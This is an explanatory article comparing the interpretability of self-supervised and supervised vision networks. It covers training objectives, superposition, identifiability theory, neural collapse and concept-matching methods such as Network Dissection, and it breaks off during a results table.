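# Does self-supervised pretraining make neural networks harder to interpret than supervised training?

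## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to a set of target answers. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network ends up computing inside, and interpretability research tries to find that out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern tools from inspecting single neurons by hand in the mid-2010s to automatically extracting features from very large models by 2024.

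The target answers can come from people, who label each training example, or from the data itself. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) reviewed the field in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. They found that most work on the insides of image networks had studied networks that learned from labels, and they warned that researchers understood very little of what networks trained without labels learn. The question is whether the source of the answers affects how hard a network is to understand when size, architecture and training data are the same.

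### Where the training answers come from

In supervised training, a network learns from examples that people have labeled. The standard example is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network receives a photo and produces a score for each class, and training raises the score of the class named in the label. If a photo of a beagle on a sofa is labeled "beagle", training doesn't reward the network for recognizing the sofa.

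Self-supervised pretraining uses a pretext task, which the survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) defines as a task whose training signal comes directly from the data, without manual labels. Researchers designed the early pretext tasks by hand. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) turned colour photos grey and trained a network to predict the missing colours. Ladybirds are usually red and leaves are usually green, so a network predicts colours better if it can tell the two apart. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) cut each photo into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained a network to identify the shuffle. A network does better at this if it has learned that a dog's head belongs above its paws. The colour of the coat helps little, since the tiles share it. But a network can also solve the puzzle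 by matching edges across the tile borders, without learning anything about dogs, so Noroozi and Favaro left random gaps between the tiles. Such shortcuts are a standing worry with pretext tasks, because a network learns whatever solves the task, and that may not be what its designers intended.

Contrastive learning compares images with one another. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a program takes a batch of N photos and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network turns each of the 2N views into a vector, and for every view training lowers the quantity

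loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the view and its partner from the same photo, the sum runs over all 2N − 1 other views in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the closest matches count. The loss is low when partners have similar vectors and all other pairs have dissimilar ones. A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its hind legs should therefore get similar vectors. With cropping alone, the network could match partners by colour, because patches of one photo tend to share colours. The colour distortion is added to block this shortcut. The loss also pushes apart two different photos of beagles, because there are no labels to group them.

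Self-distillation does not push the outputs for different photos apart. In DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" with the same architecture. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. After each update, they become λ times the old teacher weights plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. The teacher receives only large crops of a photo, while the student also receives small ones. Given a close-up of a dog's ear, for example, the student has to match the teacher's output for most of the dog. The networks could match by giving the same output for every photo. DINO prevents this collapse by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output, which keeps any one dimension from dominating,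 and sharpening the result, which keeps it from becoming uniform.

Masked reconstruction trains a network to fill in hidden parts of its input. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which builds on the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into a grid of patches. MAE hides 75% of the patches at random and predicts their pixels. The share has to be high because neighbouring patches look so alike that a network could fill in a single missing one by extending lines and textures. When three quarters of the patches in a picture of a dog are hidden, the network predicts them better if it has learned how the parts of a dog fit together.

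Next-token prediction applies a similar idea to text. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the passage reads "the dog wagged its tail", training raises the probability that the network assigns to "tail" after "the dog wagged its". GPT and its successors learned this way.

Current models combine these methods. DINOv2 uses both self-distillation and masked prediction, but it predicts the teacher's encoding of a hidden patch rather than the patch's pixels (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023, *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*). DINOv3 adds another loss term, Gram anchoring, which according to *DIME* (2026) stops patch-level features from degrading over long training runs. A finding about DINOv3 is therefore hard to attribute to any one pretext task.

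CLIP and SigLIP are language-supervised models, which learn to match images with their captions. They are neither self-supervised nor supervised in the usual sense, because people wrote the captions but did not pick them from a fixed list of classes. A caption such as "a dog asleep on a red sofa" describes the animal, its state, the furniture and a colour, so it gives the model more human guidance than a class label does. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well people understand the features of six vision transformers, also distinguishes CLIP and SigLIP from the purely self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3.

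### Units, features and the tools for reading them

Each layer of a network consists of units (neurons, or channels in a convolutional network), and each unit responds to an input with a number, its activation. A unit fires when its activation is high, and it is polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle resemblance among the three and found none. Polysemantic units make a network laborious to trace, because a single connection between two units with five meanings each could link 25 different pairs of meanings.

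Suppose the same layer has a unit B, whose activation goes up for dogs and down for wheels. The activations of A and B are then (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a wheel. Unit A's activation is the same for both, but the sum A + B is 2 for a dog and 0 for a wheel, and the difference A − B is 0 for a dog and 2 for a wheel. These two combinations are features. A feature is a direction in the layer's activation space that represents some property of the input, and it doesn't have to match a single unit.

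So far the layer stores two features in two units without overlap. Suppose it must also store "grass", which raises B alone and produces (0, 1). Three directions cannot all be at right angles in a two-dimensional space, and the dog reading, A + B, is now 1 for an empty lawn. If later layers ignore readings below 1.5, this overlap causes no error. The scheme fails only when a wheel stands on grass, because the wheel reading drops from 2 to 1 and later layers ignore it. Storing more features than a layer has units is called superposition. It is useful when features are sparse because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, few features are then active on any one input and most potential collisions never happen.

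*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, where polysemantic and clean units can form side by side in one layer. Superposition can produce polysemantic units, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cautions that the two are not the same. In the example, unit A was already polysemantic before grass was added.

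A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo the packing by rewriting activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. A good SAE would turn the toy layer's two numbers into three entries, "dog", "wheel" and "grass", most of them zero for any given photo. Colin and colleagues used dictionaries with ten times as many entries as the layer had units, and allowed 38 active entries per image patch.

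An SAE learns features without researchers specifying them in advance. To look for a specific property, researchers train a probe, which is a simple predictor, usually linear, that predicts that property from the activations. A probe for "dog" would learn something close to A + B. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of a single input that most affected a chosen output or feature. For unit A and a photo of a dog beside a car, the map should highlight the dog and the wheels.

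### Four meanings of "harder"

Studies that call one network harder to interpret than another may have measured any of these:

- fewer of its units match an entry in a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of concepts that people have named;
- people do worse at predicting where its features will fire, or at describing what they stand for;
- probes recover known properties, such as colour or object class, less accurately;
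- its output for one particular input is harder to explain.

A network can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show this most clearly in *Network Dissection*, a method that scores units against a concept vocabulary. They randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Yet the rotation lost no information, because a following layer that first reverses it computes exactly what the original network did. A linear probe can absorb the rotation in the same way. Similarly, in the dog-and-wheel layer before grass is added, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one clean dog unit and one clean wheel unit without changing what the layer encodes.

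Decoding can also fail when naming succeeds. Laina and colleagues give the example of a representation that sorts shapes into four distinct clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The clusters can be arranged so that a straight line separates squares from circles but not red from blue. A linear probe for colour then does no better than chance, although anyone who looks at the clusters can name all four.

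Scores against a vocabulary can disagree with human judgement because, as Bau and colleagues point out, a unit that tracks an understandable concept scores badly if the vocabulary lacks that concept. Colin and colleagues test two parts of human understanding separately, because people may be able to predict where a feature will fire without being able to describe it. A single output may also be easy to explain when the unit behind it is not. Unit A fires for both dogs and wheels, but its saliency map for a photo of a dog alone highlights only the dog.

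### Why the comparison is hard

Running the same tool on a well-known self-supervised model and a well-known supervised one compares much more than two training objectives. The most visible difference is in the training data. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and SEER, another self-supervised model, from a billion, while ImageNet has 1.2 million. The kind of image also matters. Balestriero and colleagues describe ImageNet and similar collections as roughly balanced between classes, with one prominent object often at the centre. A network that trains on ImageNet without the labels, as DINO did, still benefits from that human selection. Even the DINOv2 collection was built by searching a larger pool for images similar to those in curated sets.

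Size and architecture vary too. Caron and colleagues list a SimCLR network with 375 million parameters next to a standard supervised one with 23 million. Unlike an ordinary classifier, Noroozi and Favaro's puzzle network processes each tile separately until its last layers. DINOv2 cuts an image into 256 patches, while the other five models in Colin and colleagues' study use 196.

Self-supervised and supervised training also differ in length. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and compared it with supervised networks trained for 90. The default for MAE is 800. Contrastive learning also benefits from larger batches and stronger distortion of the images.

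Matching the settings does not fully solve the problem, because the same setting can suit one objective and hurt the other. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full, the ImageNet accuracy of a probe on SimCLR rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Using the same distortion for both networks therefore puts one at a disadvantage, while tuning it separately for each means that they differ in more than their objective.

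The comparison also depends on which layers are studied. SimCLR discards its final layers after training, and MAE discards its whole decoder. He and colleagues note that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, so the last layer of one network may have no close counterpart in another. Training data can differ too. Colin and colleagues matched their main supervised baseline to the self-supervised models in size but not in training data, and they attribute the differences they found to large-scale, general-purpose pretraining rather than to a particular objective.

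The argument that self-supervised pretraining makes networks harder to interpret starts with the lack of labels. Supervised training teaches a network to sort images into categories that people already have words for, and no self-supervised pretext task does so directly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) argues that classification strengthens the link between single units and human categories, although it does not create the underlying organisation.

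The opposite argument is that labels are a poor guide to what is in a picture. Caron and colleagues object that a label often reduces a whole image to one concept from a preset list. They point to the object outlines in DINO's attention maps, which show how strongly the network draws on each patch of the image. *ProtoSSL* (2026) argues that self-supervised training already recovers patterns that reflect the structure of the data, and that labels serve mainly to tie those patterns to a particular task.

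## What theory predicts from the training objective

Both arguments depend on what a network must represent to reach a low loss, and part of that question has a mathematical answer.

### Recovering the hidden factors

Suppose a few hidden factors, such as an object's size, its position and the brightness of the scene, determine each image. A generating process g turns a list of factor values z into an image x = g(z), and a network f turns the image into a vector f(x). The network has recovered the factors if f(x) is a simple function of z. An identifiability result is a proof that training must lead to such a network.

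Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved one for contrastive learning in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). In their model of the data, z is drawn uniformly from a sphere, and no two points on the sphere produce the same image. If one view has factors z, its partner has factors z̃ with a probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, so partners tend to have similar factors, and more so when κ is large.

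The proof starts from the fact that the contrastive loss approaches a cross-entropy (plus constants) as the number of non-matching images goes to infinity. This cross-entropy compares the true distribution of partners with the distribution that the network's similarity scores imply. It is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which requires f(x)·f(x̃) to be a fixed multiple of z·z̃ for every pair of images. A map of the sphere that preserves these products up to a fixed multiple can only rotate, reflect or rescale it, so a network that minimizes the loss recovers every factor up to those changes.

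Zimmermann and colleagues checked this on simulated data with ten factors, scrambled by a random network. A linear regression from the learned vectors explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors when the assumptions held, and at least 98.1% when the data broke them in various ways. The same regression from the scrambled data explained about two thirds of the variance. Recovery fell sharply when images in general were more alike than partners, because the network could no longer tell partners from other pairs.

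Ordinary classification has a similar guarantee, which Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. Their data model gives each class c a point v_c on the sphere, and the factors of an image in that class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c. The network ends in a linear classifier with one weight vector w_c per class. At the lowest possible loss, its predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. If the classes are equally common, it follows that for any two classes a and c

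β (w_c − w_a)·f(x) = κ (v_c − v_a)·z

where β is a learned scale. Each pair of classes supplies one linear equation between the learned vector and the factors. With enough classes pointing in enough directions, the equations determine z completely, and f(x) has to be a linear function of z. A d-dimensional z needs at least d + 1 classes, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet could meet this condition for at most 999 dimensions.

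The proof also holds when the labels mean nothing to people, as in a pretext task where every training image is its own class. Reizinger and colleagues treat supervised training as a special case of that task. In their simulations, class labels led to better linear recovery than image-by-image labels in all but one setting. With class labels, recovery fell from 99.8% with 5 hidden dimensions to 82.1% with 20, which is a concern for real photos because they may have many more.

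Their tests on images gave similar results. On Shapes 3D, a set of rendered scenes, they trained a convolutional network only to predict a category. A linear readout of the network's activations predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. On real photos, linear probes of two supervised ImageNet networks did significantly better than chance at predicting most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as differences in texture and shape.

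If interpretability is measured by how well a probe can recover known properties, these theorems give no reason to expect self-supervised networks to be harder to interpret. But neither theorem covers masked reconstruction or self-distillation, and some real factors, such as the orientation of an object, do not fit the assumed sphere. Reizinger and colleagues also point out that the contrastive guarantee applies to the network's final output, although practitioners usually discard the last few layers. Their own result applies to the layer that practitioners keep.

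### Why recovered factors can be invisible in single units

The guarantees leave room for a rotation like the one that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet, which hides concepts from anyone who inspects single units but not from a linear probe. Take two uncorrelated factors with equal variance: the size of a dog, s, and the brightness of the scene, b. One network might have a unit for each. Another might rotate them by 45 degrees:

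unit 1 = (s − b)/√2  
unit 2 = (s + b)/√2

A large dog in average light (s = 1, b = 0) produces an activation of 0.71 in both units. An average dog in bright light (s = 0, b = 1) produces −0.71 in unit 1 and 0.71 in unit 2. Both units respond to both factors, and each unit explains only half the variance of either factor. A probe can still recover both factors exactly, since (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 equals s and (unit 2 − unit 1)/√2 equals b.

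Neither loss favours one network over the other. The contrastive loss depends only on dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors rotate together. In a classifier, rotating the class weights w_c along with f(x) leaves every score unchanged. Some pretext tasks also penalize correlated units, but this would not favour either network, because units 1 and 2 are already uncorrelated.

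*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation as an example of polysemantic units without superposition, because the two feature directions stay at right angles.

Some losses single out the individual factors. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that if the factors fill a convex region, such as a box, and both the data and the loss use a suitable non-Euclidean distance, the network recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale. This works because rotation preserves straight-line distance but not other measures, such as the sum of absolute differences. By that measure, the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart before a 45-degree rotation and 1.41 apart after it. In simulations, the average correlation between single outputs and factors was above 98% when the network had either the right distance or a box-shaped output space. With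 neither, it fell to between 44% and 60%, although linear recovery in such settings stayed above 99%. SimCLR's similarity score doesn't change under rotation, so the stronger guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Architecture also affects whether single units are readable. *Toy Models of Superposition* distinguishes layers with a privileged basis from layers without one. A layer has a privileged basis if something in its design makes the unit axes special, such as a ReLU, which sets each unit's negative values to zero. Rotating the activations before a ReLU changes the result, so training somewhat favors features that line up with units. Nothing similar favors alignment in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Supervised and self-supervised networks can both contain either kind of layer. On this account, the readability of single units depends more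 on the architecture and the similarity measure than on whether training uses labels.

### Neural collapse and clustering

The identifiability proofs assume an ideal network with unlimited data. Real classifiers see a finite set of images, and late in training their last layer often takes on a very simple shape. All training images of one class converge to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes end up as far apart as possible. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 as neural collapse. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, looked for the same thing in networks trained without labels. One of their measures compares the spread within two classes, i and j, to the distance between their means μ:

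V = (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

V is zero when collapse is complete. A looser test assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean and counts how often this is correct.

Neural collapse and the theorem about classification seem to conflict because they assume different amounts of overlap between classes. If every beagle photo maps to one point, no probe on that layer can recover whether the beagle is on a sofa, yet under the theorem all factors survive. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, any image could belong to any class with some probability, and computing those probabilities requires z. In a finite training set where each image has one certain label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1, and differences among beagles stop being useful. A simulation by Reizinger and colleagues fits this explanation, with linear recovery dropping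 from 99.7% to 65.5% when the images lay much closer to their class points (κ = 50 instead of 10).

Ben-Shaul and colleagues tested the self-supervised case by training a network with VICReg on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. VICReg trains a network to produce matching vectors for two views of an image, while other terms in the loss keep each output dimension varied and the dimensions uncorrelated. The network's vectors collapsed around single images rather than classes. On many altered copies of 500 photos, the nearest-mean test matched almost every copy to its original. The same test assigned training images to the correct class about 41% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing and 100% for a supervised network.

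That gap disappeared on new images, where the self-supervised network did slightly better than the supervised one, although the supervised network improved considerably when it also trained on altered images. Much of the supervised network's tidy clustering was therefore specific to its training set.

The network learned to group copies of the same photo early in training, while its grouping by class kept improving for much longer. During that time the view-matching part of the loss hardly changed, and the gains came from the terms that prevent collapse. Ben-Shaul and colleagues could not explain why those terms should sort images by class, but they showed that the sorting isn't arbitrary. They took a classifier's predictions at different stages of its training, from nearly random to nearly correct, and used them as alternative labels. Probes on the self-supervised network did better the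 closer these labels were to the real classes. The network also grouped images into broader categories, such as fish.

A fully collapsed layer is easy to describe because it contains one point per class and each class has a name. This is partly because the layer has lost the differences between inputs of the same class. A self-supervised layer that still separates one beagle photo from another leaves more to explain.

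Collapse should also give supervised networks more units that detect the classes in their labels. A unit detects a class well if the class means differ by more than the spread within each class, so reducing the spread improves every unit on which the means differ, even in a rotated layer. *The Signs Were Always There* reports such a difference between DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer with the same architecture. It scored each unit by how often the unit ranked an image from a group of ImageNet classes, such as fish or furniture, above an image from outside the group. The median number of units per group that scored above 0.70 was 12 in the supervised network and 5 in DINOv2. The best single units often had similar scores, such as 0.81 in the supervised network and 0.82 in DINOv2 for primates. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective, because the supervised network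 had trained on the classes in these groups and the two networks learned from different images.

### Superposition and the number of useful distinctions

Rotation and collapse both leave open how many features a layer stores. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network compresses n features into m units and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx  
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on that feature. With five features and two units, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

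An example from Shi and colleagues shows why rare features can share a unit. Two features, each present independently with probability p, share one unit whose activation is the first minus the second. A positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second, so errors occur only when both are present and cancel out. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a unit that stores one feature and ignores the other. When p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. But a linear probe on the shared unit explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A low probe score may therefore mean that a property is in superposition rather than absent from the network.

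The training objective determines how important each property is. In supervised training, a property matters if it helps to tell the classes apart, and a red sofa in the photo does little to help identify a dog as a beagle. Contrastive learning also has to tell one beagle photo from another, so the sofa, the lawn and the dog's pose can all help lower the loss. If more properties matter and the layer is no wider, the toy model predicts more sharing. This prediction relies on analogy, because the toy networks reconstruct artificial features and don't learn from labels or pairs of views.

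There are good reasons to doubt this. Contrastive learning also makes some properties less useful. Strong colour distortion, for example, makes colour a poor way to match two views of an image, while a supervised classifier can still use colour to recognize a ladybird. A classifier with 1,000 labels can also use more than 1,000 features, because features such as ears, fur and wheels help it tell the classes apart. Even one direction per class can be too many to fit at right angles in a layer. The supervised vision transformer that Reizinger and colleagues probed has 1,000 classes but only 768 dimensions in its last layer.

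The toy model itself raises a more serious problem. When all features are equally important and far outnumber the units, the number stored per unit depends on how rare the features are, not on how many there are. So if labels already make far more features useful than a layer has units, a richer objective might change which features the network stores without changing how many. It could still make the network store more features per unit if the extra features were rarer, as a particular pattern on a dog's collar is rarer than dogs are.

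Later toy models show that the outcome also depends on the data and the width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and distinguishes a partial phase, in which the network represents only some features, from a full phase, in which it represents all of them. In the strongest form of superposition studied in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a layer of width m could represent up to around m²/2 features well, or about 295,000 for a layer of 768 units.

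To test the prediction in real networks, researchers need to count features without knowing in advance what they are. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. They compute each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation, and from these shares an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. Three equally active entries in a two-unit layer give F = 3 and a ratio of 1.5. If one entry accounts for 80% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 1.9 and the ratio is just below 1. On toy networks, where the true value is known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94.

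Bereska and colleagues tested how more demanding training changes the number of features in a network, though they did not compare self-supervised with supervised networks. They trained image classifiers on 2 to 10 classes and added adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. A harder task therefore does not always pack more features into a network, and can reduce their number when the network has little spare capacity.

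Their results also show that superposition and polysemantic units can move in opposite directions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut the effective number of features by up to half. Earlier work had found that it makes units more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several units so that the feature survives when one is switched off. Shi and colleagues also describe units that become polysemantic by chance, because of their starting weights, even though the layer has room for every feature. Counting polysemantic units in a self-supervised network would therefore not show whether it packs in more features than a supervised one.

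Superposition can also distort comparisons between two networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) compared DINO with CLIP using both their raw activations and the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from those activations. The two methods gave systematically different estimates of how well the models align, in the direction that a theory of superposition predicts. Neither model is a supervised classifier, so the result is not evidence about whether supervised or self-supervised training packs features more densely.

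Bereska and colleagues report their highest ratio, about 20 effective features per unit, in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small self-supervised language model. They caution against treating such counts as absolute, because the autoencoder's settings affect them. A fair test of the prediction would apply identical autoencoders to two networks that have the same architecture and training images and differ only in their objective.

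## Matching units and clusters to lists of named concepts

Researchers compared supervised and self-supervised networks long before they had sparse autoencoders. They checked each unit in a layer against a list of named concepts and counted the matches. Newer methods match combinations of units or clusters of images, and some use much longer lists.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection needs images labelled with where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues built Broden, a collection of such images, by merging five existing datasets. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. Most of the concepts are objects and scenes, but the list also includes object parts, materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The other labels mark individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

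The method then scores every unit in a layer:

1. It runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activations. In a convolutional layer these form a coarse grid for each image, with one number per location.
2. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
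4. It compares the mask with the labeled pixels of each concept, across all images together:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either)

A unit is a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is assigned to the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is the number of distinct concepts that have a detector, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the score.

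Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total, so each unit's mask covers 500 pixels. Dogs cover 4,000 pixels, and 300 pixels of one unit's mask lie on a dog. The union is 500 + 4,000 − 300 = 4,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/4,200, or 0.071, and the unit counts as a dog detector. Grass covers 10,000 pixels, and 150 of them are in the same mask. The IoU for grass is 150/10,350, or 0.014, which is too low for the unit to count as a grass detector.

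The scores are low because the mask is so small. Even a unit whose whole mask lay on dogs would score only 500/4,000, or 0.125. In this example, no unit could reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12,500 pixels, an eighth of the total. Every pixel in Broden has one of the 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and its highest possible score is about 0.055. A very common colour might have no detectors simply because it covers too many pixels. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

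Human raters also checked Network Dissection's labels for an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. In its last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted Network Dissection's label 71% of the time, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the first-layer units that people found easy to describe.

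### Twelve early self-supervised networks

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, compared 12 self-supervised networks with supervised ones. The pretext tasks included colouring grey photos, solving jigsaw puzzles, filling in a missing region, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a frame. Eleven of the 12 networks used AlexNet or a close variant, and one used the larger VGG. The supervised AlexNets had learned to classify either objects in ImageNet or scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, in the Places photo collection.

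A supervised AlexNet trained on Places had the most distinct detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it only received grey images. The puzzle and sound networks did have some object and part detectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute these differences to what each task requires. Recognizing people and cars helps a network predict sounds, while recognizing textures may be enough to colour a photo. They concluded that a self-supervised task is a much weaker source of interpretable concepts than a large labeled dataset.

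Other results in the same work make it hard to attribute the difference to labels alone. Among supervised networks, training on Places produced more detectors than training on ImageNet. The number of detectors also varied by architecture, with ResNet having the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues found many more detectors, at about the same accuracy, when they removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the width of its last convolutional layer. The self-supervised networks also had different training data from the supervised ones, since several learned from video.

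The self-supervised networks were weaker in general. When Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network, those built on supervised networks did much better. Across the networks, accuracy and the number of object detectors tended to rise together. The early pretext tasks may therefore have produced few object detectors because they taught the networks little about objects, and a better task without labels might have produced more. Zhou and colleagues also found many object detectors in a ResNet-18 they trained to write captions, so class labels are not essential, although captions are still a form of human guidance.

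Contrastive learning, self-distillation and masked reconstruction have since replaced these pretext tasks, and an MIT thesis later applied Network Dissection to a contrastive network. The 2017 comparison is therefore poor evidence about DINOv3, though it is good evidence that units reflect what a task requires.

### Concepts that several units share

A low count can mean that a layer lacks a concept, or that the concept is spread over several units, as in the AlexNet layer that Bau and colleagues rotated. The count fell gradually as they rotated the layer further. Zhou and colleagues retrained the top layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations and, for comparison, on the original ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so the network could learn from the rotated layer almost equally well.

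If self-supervised networks spread concepts more widely, counting single units would understate what they represent. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this by letting units work together. For each of 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, they trained one weight per unit and combined the thresholded activations at each location:

M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where unit k's activation is above its top-0.5% threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Locations where M is above one half form the combined mask. Fong and Vedaldi then compared this mask's IoU on new images with that of the best single unit.

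Combining units improved the scores of supervised networks by a factor of two to four, and those of five self-supervised AlexNets by a factor of five to six. The AlexNets had learned from tasks such as tracking objects in video, predicting sound and working out how the camera moved. Fong and Vedaldi take the larger improvement as a sign that self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way.

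The ratios call for some caution because a low starting value makes a large ratio easier to reach. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is fivefold, but it is a smaller gain than a threefold rise from 0.05 to 0.15. Still, the result fits the theory that training need not assign one concept to one unit.

Supervised networks spread concepts across units too. Fong and Vedaldi found that in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, a weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of the concepts. Most of the exceptions were rare or very small concepts, which had too little data to train the weights. Scores for objects peaked with 16 units, and scores for colours with 128. Units also contributed to several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, but Network Dissection would have given it only one label.

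### Predicting clusters from concepts

Laina and colleagues avoid the problem of rotated units by looking at which images a network groups together, since rotation does not change these groups. Their method, quantized reverse probing, runs ImageNet photos through a network and sorts the resulting vectors into 1,000 clusters of nearby points. Each photo also gets a list of concepts marked present or absent. The list includes the photo's ImageNet label, and other classifiers add objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours, style and mood. A linear model then learns to predict the cluster from the concepts, the reverse of an ordinary probe.

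The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts:

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

H(cluster) measures the uncertainty about which cluster a photo belongs to, and the other term measures the uncertainty that remains once we know the photo's concepts. Laina and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the linear model's errors on photos it did not train on. An imperfect model can only overestimate this term, so the method tends to understate how well the concepts describe the clusters.

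The earlier example had red and blue squares and circles in four equally common clusters. Before one knows a shape's concepts, the uncertainty about its cluster is 2 bits. If the list includes both colour and shape, no uncertainty remains and the score is 2 bits. If the list leaves out colour, each shape could still belong to either of two clusters, so the score falls to 1 bit even though the network is the same.

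Laina and colleagues report a normalised score, given here on a scale up to 100. The supervised ResNet-50 scored 83.2, about 12 points more than the best self-supervised ResNet-50s, which both scored about 71.5. Those were OBoW, which uses clustering during training, and the contrastive method MoCo-v3. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the supervised network scored 94.4, about 13 points more than DINO, which scored 81.5.

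Changing the architecture made a difference of similar size:

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 (contrastive) | 71.5 | 79.1 | +7.6 |
| DINO (self-distillation) | 68.7 | 81.5 | +12.7 |
| Supervised | 83.2 | 94.4 | +11.2 |

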